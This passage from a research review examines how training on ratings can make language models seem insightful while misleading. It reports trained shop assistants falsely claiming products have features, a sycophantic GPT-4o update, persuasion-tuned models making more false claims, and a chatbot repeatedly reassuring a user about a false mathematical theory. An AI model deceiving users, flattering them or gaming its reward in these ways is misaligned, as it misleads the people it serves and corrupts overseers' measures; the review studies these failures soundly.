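Wen and colleagues replied that they had meant the reward model to be flawed, because people with little time can't check a long source for every answer, and a reward model without the passage represents that kind of supervision realistically. They added that shortened inputs are common outside the richest companies, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper didn't mention these choices. An appendix table omits the passage from the inputs of both the reward model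 and the language model, so readers would have had trouble noticing that the two models' inputs differed.

The reply is fairly convincing about the reward model, since users rating answers on an unfamiliar subject often can't check them either. It is less convincing about the shortened passages. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a text would have no reason to hide most of the text from it, and hiding it left the model with little to learn except how to argue for guesses.

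The result with human evaluators still holds for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. After the models were trained, evaluators approved many more of their wrong answers, even though they had the full passages and three minutes to use them. The arguments that persuaded them had earned high scores from a reward model that didn't have the passages. However, the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large it would be.

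The criticism affects the programming result less. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward in this task came from an automatic check, so the result is better evidence about weak tests than about human ratings.

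### Measuring indifference to the truth

A model can make a false claim because it has the facts wrong or because its claims don't depend on the facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to separate these cases with a measure based on Frankfurt's idea that bullshitters are indifferent to the truth. For each statement, they estimated the model's "belief" $p$, the probability it gave to the statement being true when they asked it a multiple-choice question. They then recorded whether the model's answer to a user claimed that the statement was true ($y = 1$) or false ($y = 0$). The Bullshit Index is

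$$\text{index} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\bar{p}_1 - \bar{p}_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\bar{p}_1$ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, and $\bar{p}_0$ is its average belief in those it claims are false. The term $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements the model claims are true. The value $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the beliefs, and an index of 1 means the two have no linear relationship.

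Suppose a customer wants a certain feature, and the model gives six products probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of having it. The standard deviation of these probabilities is 0.311. If the model claims the feature only for the first three products, its average belief is 0.8 for those three and 0.2 for the rest, so $r$ is $0.6/0.311 \times 0.5$, or 0.96, and the index is 0.04. The table shows this case and four others.

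| Products that the model claims have the feature | $r$ | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The three most likely | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| The three least likely | −0.96 | 0.04 |
| All except the least likely | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| All except the one at 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All six | undefined | undefined |

The second model lies consistently and gets the same low score as the honest one, which follows Frankfurt's view that liars have to keep track of the truth. A weakness of the index is that it can rise just because a model has become more willing to say yes. The third model still says yes to the claims it finds most likely and no to the rest, but it needs less confidence to say yes. In signal detection terms, its response bias has changed and its sensitivity hasn't, yet its index rises from 0.04 to 0.42. The last model promises the feature whatever it believes, but it has no score, because a correlation can't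 be calculated when every answer is the same.

### An assistant that pleases shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as assistants in an imaginary shop. The customer saw only each product's price, while the assistant also had a list of features. The customer asked for a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the list showed that the cheapest product had it, showed that it didn't, or gave no information. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

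| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one example, the customer needed a microwave with a quick-start button. The list showed the button for two of the three models and gave no information about the third, which was the cheapest. Before training, the assistant said it was unclear whether the third had the button. After training, it said all three had it and recommended the cheapest. Training had a similar effect on Llama-2-7B, whose false claims rose from 18.8% to 70.9% when the product lacked the feature.

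The Bullshit Index rose from 0.379 to 0.665 after training. According to Liang and colleagues, training mainly changed what the models claimed and left their beliefs largely intact. The trained models often claimed that a product had a feature even when they gave this a low probability. Some of the rise in the index could be the change in response bias described above, but the false claims can mislead customers either way. If the beliefs are intact, developers could catch some of these claims by asking the model the same question directly. The measure of belief is limited, though, because it uses only the probability of the first token in a multiple-choice answer.

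*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier work that produced the trained models. Both papers call the training RLHF, but the preference data came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. It played the customers, chose what to buy and picked which of two conversations it preferred. It made that choice before finding out whether the purchase had the required feature, so a conversation could win with false promises without being penalised for them.

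Liang and colleagues also scored the purchases. A product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. As training continued, customers' satisfaction rose while the average value of their purchases fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Showing them simulated outcomes before they gave ratings largely prevented this.

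These conditions made it easy for training to reward false claims. When a product lacked the feature, an honest answer was bound to disappoint the customer. This is a strong negative correlation between appeal and truth, so under the selection model described earlier, we should expect selection to reduce truth. Real customers might become suspicious if every product had what they wanted, and chatbots answer many questions whose true answers are not bad news. The experiment therefore clearly demonstrates the mechanism in a narrow setting, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in commercial training.

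### Whether the text also became empty

*Machine Bullshit* also directly tests whether this training makes text emptier. Liang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini model to look for four kinds of misleading language. One was "empty rhetoric", which they define as fluent and seemingly persuasive text without substance. The others were unverified claims, vague qualifiers such as "many experts say", and true statements that mislead by leaving something out, which philosophers call paltering.

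All four became more common after training. In the shop, empty rhetoric rose by 39.8%, vague qualifiers by 26.8%, unverified claims by 55.6% and paltering by 57.8%. The increases were much smaller on subjects the training had not used, at between 4% and 10% for a set of political questions and a broader set of requests for advice.

People hardly agree about what counts as empty rhetoric. Liang and colleagues had 1,200 people judge 30 conversations, with ten people checking each conversation for each kind of language. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for vague qualifiers.

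The AI judge matched the majority verdict on empty rhetoric 70% of the time. It matched every verdict on which at least 80% of people agreed, but the paper doesn't say how many there were. In a second study, the majority agreed with all of the judge's verdicts, but these participants had already read its reasoning, which probably influenced them. The increase in empty rhetoric is therefore real only if o3-mini can recognise something that people can't reliably recognise. The figures on product features don't have this problem, because it is much easier to tell whether an answer claims that a microwave has a certain button.

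The researchers also estimated how each kind of language affected the value of purchases. After training, paltering reduced that value by 0.89 and unverified claims reduced it by 0.53. Empty rhetoric had no clear effect before or after training. This is unsurprising, since telling customers that a red car "combines style, charm, and adventure" doesn't mislead them about a specific feature. A reader looking for advice might still be worse off with a paragraph like that instead of an answer, but this measure wouldn't detect it.

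The paper reports a Bullshit Index of 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on the requests for advice, which would make both models almost completely indifferent to the truth. These scores are doubtful because the correlations listed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, would give 0.52 and 0.87 by the paper's own formula. The test also checked only whether the assistant disclosed a known drawback, so an answer that left it out counted the same as one that denied it.

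Prompting can also increase empty rhetoric. When Liang and colleagues told six existing models to reason before answering, empty rhetoric became more common in all of them. It also became more common when they told the models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's. A developer who finds empty rhetoric in a model's answers therefore can't assume that ratings caused it.

### An update that users liked

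The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is evidence from a product in public use. OpenAI said that each change in the update, including the extra reward for thumbs-up ratings, had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Before its release, the model's results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong.

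Thumbs-up ratings were among the measures in the user trial, so OpenAI was partly testing the model with the same kind of data it had used to train it. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their ratings will become more flattering and then do well in the trial. A test can expose this problem only if it measures something the reward doesn't. The expert testers provided such a measure, but OpenAI gave it less weight.

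Users helped to correct the mistake. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it had concluded from early use, including user feedback, that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. People can evidently object to a model's general behaviour even when they rate individual answers favourably.

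The case is limited evidence about truthfulness. OpenAI was giving an early assessment of its own mistake, and said only that the changes "may have played a part". It didn't publish a comparison of the model trained with and without the thumbs-up data, or any figures on accuracy. A chatbot can also encourage someone's anger without making a false claim. The update therefore shows that favourable ratings can hide a serious fault, but it does not show that the ratings made the model less accurate.

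OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over faults in behaviour even when the data from user trials look good.

### Selecting answers that change people's minds

Accuracy is easier to assess in experiments on political persuasion, because researchers can check the models' claims as well as measure how far people change their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An AI system with web search checked 466,769 of the models' claims, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

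Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This is similar to picking the best-rated draft in the selection model, except that the rating was a predicted change of opinion. The table compares this method with others. Persuasion is measured in points on the 100-point scale, and accuracy in percentage points in the share of claims that the checker rated as accurate.

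| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 on average | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
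| Instructing Llama-3.1-405B to use invented information | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Accuracy fell slightly with the reward model, the method closest to training on approval. It fell much more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI changed many things between them and didn't publish the details, so we can't tell whether user ratings caused the larger drop.

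More persuasive models aren't necessarily less accurate. Among open models given the same later training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A more capable model can presumably find more good arguments, but a method that selects only for persuasion doesn't favour true arguments over false ones.

The evidence suggests that falsehoods were no more persuasive than the truth. A model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that false claims made the models more persuasive once they controlled for the total number of claims. The models persuaded people by making many specific claims, and when they made more claims, a higher share were wrong.

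The researchers estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average, and that 29.7% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. The listener would hear about three times as many accurate claims (15.5 instead of 4.7) and seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 instead of 0.9).

Text like this has substance, because a reader could check each of its claims. When researchers selected replies for their effect on people's opinions, they mostly got more claims and more errors. Vague, uplifting text would probably do badly in a political argument, where people want reasons. Advice on how to live or lead a team may be different, since readers have fewer facts to ask for, but these experiments didn't include it.

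### Claims that teach and claims that only seem to

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people, again in written conversations about British policy. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated subject did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a separate experiment, a model increased donations to Save the Children by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did, compared with the same kind of unrelated conversation.

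The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, it made an average of about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI.

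Participants also rated how much they had learned from each conversation, a closer measure of felt insight than anything in the preference datasets. These ratings fell by about 12 points out of 100 when the researchers slowed the model down, far more than their ratings of enjoyment. However, accurate and inaccurate claims were equally strongly associated with participants' sense of having learned a lot. Participants were barely more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up when a larger share of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

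The researchers didn't randomly assign people to hear true or false claims, so conversations with more false claims may have differed in other ways. Participants also had little reason to look anything up during a paid survey. The result would be more certain if an experimenter replaced some of a model's true claims with equally specific false ones and compared the ratings.

Most of the change in opinion was temporary. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Ratings given straight after a conversation therefore greatly overstate its long-term effect on people's views.

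Hackenburg and colleagues instructed existing models to persuade but did not train them on these ratings, and some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders. Still, the results suggest that if people feel they have learned as much from false claims as from true ones, such training would reward a model for adding either. The model might add true claims at first, but once those became harder to find, it could keep raising its score with false ones.

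## Whether AI output that seems insightful holds up in use

People who rate a text right after reading it are recording a first impression. Researchers can check that impression only after someone has used the text, for example by carrying out a research idea or taking a test without help. Research ideas from a 2024 model lost much of their early appeal when experts tried them. Chatbots have helped students learn in some experiments and not in others, and students sometimes judged accurately how much they had learned. The worst failures occurred in long private conversations in which users came to believe they had made a great discovery. Results have been best in mathematics, where a program can check a proof.

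### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto collected research ideas from 49 specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and had an AI agent write ideas on the same topics. The ideas were mostly new ways of prompting language models, which a researcher could test within three months. A group of 79 specialists rated the proposals without knowing which ones the AI had written, and found the AI ideas significantly more novel.

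According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The AI ideas had therefore been selected for looking promising on paper. If the ranking favoured appeal as well as quality, we should expect some of the top-ranked ideas to work less well in practice than their ranking suggested.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 specialists reviewed the papers and code,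 again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on each of the four measures, while the human ideas fell noticeably only in their overall score. The AI ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on every measure, so the first reviewers had overrated them compared with the human ones.

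It is less certain that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones. Their final scores were lower, but with 43 projects the differences could be due to chance. The differences are statistically significant on every measure except novelty if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent. The human ideas didn't do well either. Both groups averaged below 5 for effectiveness, the score that meant mixed results compared with existing methods.

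There was also no sign that reviewers could tell from reading the ideas which ones would succeed, whether AI or humans wrote them. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. In groups this small, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 can't be distinguished from chance, so the study could have missed a modest relationship.

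The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, many of them assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. In one AI-generated idea, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", native speakers and cultural experts would rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out replaced these people with an AI judge to save time and money. A later reviewer complained that, without human ratings, nobody could tell whether the answers had improved.

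Six AI ideas lost a planned human study in this way, and no human ideas did. Leaving those six out doesn't change the main result, so overambitious plans explain only a small part of the fall. Another AI idea needed a dataset that doesn't exist.

These ideas were disappointing, but most were specific enough for the researchers to carry out and see whether the method worked. Si and colleagues ended only one project for vagueness, because the person assigned to it had to invent the details of the method. So when an idea made a good first impression but disappointed in use, it had more often made a weak claim than no claim at all.

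### Newer models

The agent in these studies used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024 that is now far behind the best. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) classes such tests among those that researchers ran only once. Without a repeat, we can't tell whether current models' ideas lose as much of their appeal.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, measured first impressions on a much larger scale. They asked 6,749 scientists to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists were more willing to adopt an AI hypothesis when it resembled their own, and they thought it more likely to be true, though less novel. This fits the suggestion that ideas appeal to people partly because they match what they already believe. Experts may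 be right to favour such ideas, but nobody tested the hypotheses.

Other researchers who have compared AI research with human research disagree about where AI falls short. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found a much larger gap in the quality of ideas (an effect size of 2.23) than in execution (0.90). *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that AI proposals in computer science trailed human papers mainly in execution. However, reviewers thought 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers were AI-generated, so suspicion about the author may have affected the scores.

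AI-generated research can also pass peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that produced ideas, experiments and papers by itself. Its developers submitted three of the papers to a machine-learning workshop, where reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which. One scored 6.33, above the average needed for acceptance. That is a fair result for a workshop, but the score reflects reviewers' opinions from reading the paper and isn't evidence that anyone could build on the work.

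Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They built a system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns the results to the model. The model then varies the ideas that worked and generates new ones.

| Task | Starting method | Best method found by AI | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to solve maths problems | 48.0% correct | 69.4% correct | 68.8% correct |
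| Train a small language model to a set standard | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The first human result came from a student on a university course and the second from a public competition. AI ideas clearly improved on both starting methods, though people had done far better in the competition. The system rewarded proposals only for their measured results, not for sounding exciting.

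When the researchers used the results to train a model by reinforcement learning, its ideas became better on average, but the best ones did not improve. The model had settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out. Rewarding results can therefore discourage bold ideas as well as empty ones.

### What people learn from a chatbot

Chatbots produce clear explanations on request, which might often lead people to overestimate how much they understand, as in the illusion of explanatory depth. Experiments support this, but not consistently.

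Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) compared learning from AI summaries with learning from web search. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports that they ran seven experiments with 10,462 people in total. Hedrih's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (2026) describes several of them. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, read about the subject using either ChatGPT or Google, and then wrote the friend advice. In the second, everyone received the same results, either as linked websites or as a single summary.

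People who used the AI summaries spent less time learning and wrote shorter, less original advice. In a further experiment, reported in infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 raters who didn't know how the advice was produced found the AI-based advice less helpful and less trustworthy. The raters only read the advice and did not test it by planting a garden.

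The chatbot users reported learning fewer new things than the people who had searched the web, and felt less ownership of their advice. Their sense of how much they had learned seems to have matched the thinner advice they wrote.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) provides some evidence of an illusion of understanding. In the study, 85 students and recent graduates each used one of four chatbots to learn about a concept and solve a logic puzzle. Those who used an ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but their explanations earned only 1.90 marks out of 3. A second chatbot was designed to explain things as the user's better-informed future self might. Its users rated their understanding slightly lower, at 4.32, but their explanations earned more marks, at 2.36.

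Each chatbot had only about 21 users, and the differences in marks for the concept could be due to chance. The result was clearer for the puzzle, where people whose chatbot guided them with hints scored much higher than users of the ordinary one (an effect size of 1.14) and didn't find the task more demanding. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than a book.

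In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only half of the groups could use AI. All the students then took a test without help, and most returned about a week later for another test and another essay.

Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second. They estimated that AI had raised their second score by 3.0 points, which is close to the measured difference. Students who had been forbidden to use AI overestimated its effect, guessing that it would have raised their second score by 25.5 points.

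Time spent may explain much of the difference from Melumad and Yun's results. Their chatbot users spent less time learning, whereas Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same period, and both spent about equally long on the task. Students with AI also shifted some of their effort from writing to reading. A student at home might well spend the time saved on something else.

How students used AI seems to matter too. Those who mostly had it write for them handed in essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but a week later, writing alone, they had no advantage. These students made up only 9% of the AI users and had chosen to work this way, so the comparison is weak by itself. But Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that randomly steered learners towards using AI for guidance instead of answers, and four found higher scores on later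 tests.

Other studies have found a wider gap between feeling and performance. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites one in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but did worse on a test than students using traditional methods. Contractor and Reyes mention a 2025 experiment with experienced programmers, who believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

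Even an occasional gap between ratings and learning matters to a developer who trains a model on students' ratings. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students reward smooth conversation and immediate answers, which spare them the effort that helps people learn. This conflict may not be inevitable, since the hints in Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment improved performance without making the task feel harder. Ratings collected after an unaided test would show more directly which features students should value.

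### Imagined discoveries

The experiments above ended with a test or an independent reader, but someone who talks to a chatbot alone for weeks may have neither. In August 2025 The New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto who began by asking ChatGPT about the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, Brooks came to believe that he and ChatGPT had developed a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and the chatbot kept reassuring him. He lost faith in the theory only after describing it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which said it was almost certainly false.

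Other accounts involve spiritual claims. On Reddit, one person wrote that their partner thought he was building an AI that gave him the answers to the universe, and that he now considered himself a superior human. Another said her mother believed she had "awakened" ChatGPT and that it was connected to the spiritual parts of the universe. A third user described considering the hypothesis that the chatbot was conscious, asking it leading questions, and getting answers that led further in the same direction. About a week after first using it, this person had a psychotic episode and ended up in a mental health facility, with no personal or family history of mental illness.

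Such stories can involve felt insight, flattery and illness, which are easy to confuse. A false theory can produce felt insight without any praise, as misleading anagrams did in the laboratory. Flattery is in the chatbot's answers, and a user can enjoy being called brilliant without having had an idea. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew made flattering answers more common. Psychosis is a medical condition that a clinician has to diagnose, and holding a mistaken theory does not prove that someone has it. The newspaper reported that Brooks had no history of mental illness.

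One may still contribute to another. Praise can discourage someone from looking for mistakes, and a person who is becoming ill may find significance in almost any reply. But individual stories can't establish how often this happens or whether the chatbot was the cause. People formed strange beliefs before chatbots existed, and those who recover from an episode have to reconstruct its causes from memory. Researchers would need to follow large numbers of users, including the many who discuss odd theories and come to no harm.

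Moderators and members of online forums, who see many papers written with a chatbot's help, recommend several checks. The simplest is to write the idea in a few sentences, without AI, and show it to people who know the subject. This shows how much content is left without the polish. They also suggest asking what the author has done to disprove the theory. If the theory is supposed to give its author a new understanding of the world, it should help them predict something that other people can't, and they could bet a small sum on the result.

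Asking the same chatbot to be "brutally honest" is a weaker check, because it may then criticise good and bad ideas as readily as it once praised them. In signal detection terms, the instruction changes the chatbot's response bias but may not change its sensitivity, its ability to tell good ideas from bad. Brooks did better by taking the theory he had developed with one chatbot to a different one, although this can also fail if both make the same mistakes.

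### The same systems with a checker

A year later, another chatbot user without mathematical training had a very different outcome. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount how this user, an Anthropic employee, asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. The hypothesis is that, of the points where a certain function equals zero, all those of one kind lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least about 42% of those points are on the line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had raised this figure to more than 66%.

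The model made every mathematical choice. It generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents working on the problem. Mathematicians then condensed the argument and checked particular steps for gaps, and Lean has now checked a formal version of the proof line by line. A second proof later gave the same figures by a different method.

An invented example shows why the checking matters. Suppose that only one of 600 ideas leads to a proof, and that an expert reading them finds 90% of good ideas promising but also 10% of bad ones. About 61 ideas will then seem promising, and each has only about a 1.5% chance of working, even though the expert has good judgment. A model that can keep working until a proof passes the checker can pursue hundreds of false leads, but a user who becomes attached to one of the 61 in a private conversation has no checker to show whether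 it works.

AI proofs checked in Lean are therefore counterexamples to the claim that AI can only imitate depth. The check doesn't depend on anyone's first impression, because Lean accepts or rejects a proof based on whether it has gaps, regardless of how elegant it is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced result and decide whether the theorem is worth knowing.

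AI can do useful research beyond proving famous theorems. Gusev and Bernal Neira told groups of agents to make progress in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, without suggesting any ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers estimated they would need at least several months to review them. They found no major scientific error in the part they had examined. The rest could contain both discoveries and mistakes, and a reader can't tell them apart by how convincing they sound.

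In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. Training may partly explain the gap, since essays have no automatic checker to supply the reward.

Part of the gap may also come from what people can measure. If a model wrote a deep essay on how to lead a team, its first readers might rate it no higher than a shallow one, just as the specialists couldn't pick out the research ideas that would work. But open-ended work can become easier to check over time. A research proposal can be partly checked once someone has spent a hundred hours on the experiment. A manager could similarly test advice by following it for six months and recording what happened, though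 few people who rate a chatbot's answer do this.

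## Whether AI judges can tell depth from nonsense

Developers often have an AI judge grade advice immediately because they can't wait six months to see whether it worked. If the judge gives empty text high grades, a model trained on those grades will learn to write more of it. The same might happen with human raters who make this mistake, but an AI judge could spread it faster, because it can grade millions of answers and its errors are less likely to cancel out than those of many people. GPT-4 gave random sentences higher ratings for depth than people did, and some newer models have given nonsense high marks for literary quality. Other recent models are good at rejecting nonsensical questions, but that may not make them good judges of prose.

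### How deep GPT-4 found random sentences

In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and five smaller models rate the profoundness of statements from Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, using the same five-point scale. GPT-4 rated the pseudo-profound sentences 3.70 on average, while people rated them 2.56.

However, GPT-4 also rated motivational quotations and mundane statements higher than people did, and by a similar amount. It ranked the three kinds of statement in the same order as people, with the quotations highest. This looks more like response bias (a general tendency to give high ratings) than low sensitivity (a poor ability to tell the kinds apart). In *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques*, ChatGPT also tended to give made-up words higher ratings for similarity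 to English than people did.

This kind of leniency would do little harm in training that compares pairs of answers, where only the difference between the two scores matters. It would do more harm if a developer kept every answer that scored above 3, since much of the nonsense would pass.

Some of the smaller models had a more serious fault. Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the nonsense, and both versions of Llama-2 overrated it more than the other statements. This narrows the gap between the ratings of empty and meaningful statements, so these models would be more likely to prefer an empty one.

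Herrera-Berg and colleagues also tried different instructions. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step made no difference. Showing it one or three examples brought its ratings of the nonsense down to about the human level and left its other ratings roughly unchanged.

We can learn little about reasoning from the first result, because the researchers had the models output only a single token, the rating. If they also did this with the step-by-step instructions, GPT-4 had no room to write out any steps. The second result is more encouraging, although the examples may just have taught GPT-4 to give spiritual vocabulary lower ratings. The human level is also a modest target. Herrera-Berg and colleagues treat any rating below 3 as meaning that a statement isn't profound, but 2 on this scale means "somewhat profound", so people hadn't fully rejected the nonsense either.

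Llama-2 rated statements higher after RLHF than before it. This hints that training on human feedback makes models more likely to overrate depth, but the evidence comes from one pair of models, and ratings rose for every kind of statement.

A student project on Llama-3 suggests instead that training on human feedback makes a model less sensitive to the difference. In the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute's *Can AI be profound*, Finn Thomas describes giving the model 600 statements, split evenly among literary quotations, pseudo-profound sentences and mundane observations. A simple program trained on the model's internal activity could sort them with 98% accuracy. But the model mainly organised them by how abstract their words were, which put the quotations close to the pseudo-profound sentences. The three kinds were harder to separate in the version trained on human feedback. Thomas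 gives no figure for that difference, so it may be small.

### Newer judges and longer texts

Nobody seems to have repeated the profundity experiment, with the same sentences and scale, on models from 2025 or 2026. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes the closest tests, by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate the literary quality of a plain passage about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. Other versions added bodily references, film noir atmosphere or technical jargon. The most extreme were close to nonsense, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on.

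Literary quality isn't the same as depth, and someone who enjoys experimental poetry might also prefer the strange version. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved, doubts that people judge very differently from AI. Having people rate the same phrases would help settle whether they do.

Heilig also found that when he added nonsense to an argument, AI judges sometimes rated it higher and sometimes lower. Nonsense makes an argument harder to follow, which could justify a lower rating but not a higher one.

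Information about the author can also sway AI judges. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared how people and 14 language models assessed literary style, and found that labels naming a human or an AI as the author swayed the models more than they swayed people. Confident wording affects reward models too. *One Bias After Another* found that they are less accurate when the correct answer expresses uncertainty.

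A judge can give consistent grades without relying on the text. In *SAGE*, Wang (2026) had language models score 100 short stories for cultural, emotional and philosophical depth. Fifty of the stories were classics, 30 were pulp fiction and 20 were written by language models. A later version of *SAGE* (2026) reports that the judge saw only the story in one condition and only its title and author in the other. The scores were almost the same in both conditions.

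Wang treats this agreement as evidence that the measurement is reliable. But a judge that reaches the same verdict without the story may be relying on the story's reputation, and it may recognise a famous story even without the title. The scores therefore don't show how well the judge would grade a new essay, which has no reputation.

### Arguments that persuade and arguments that win

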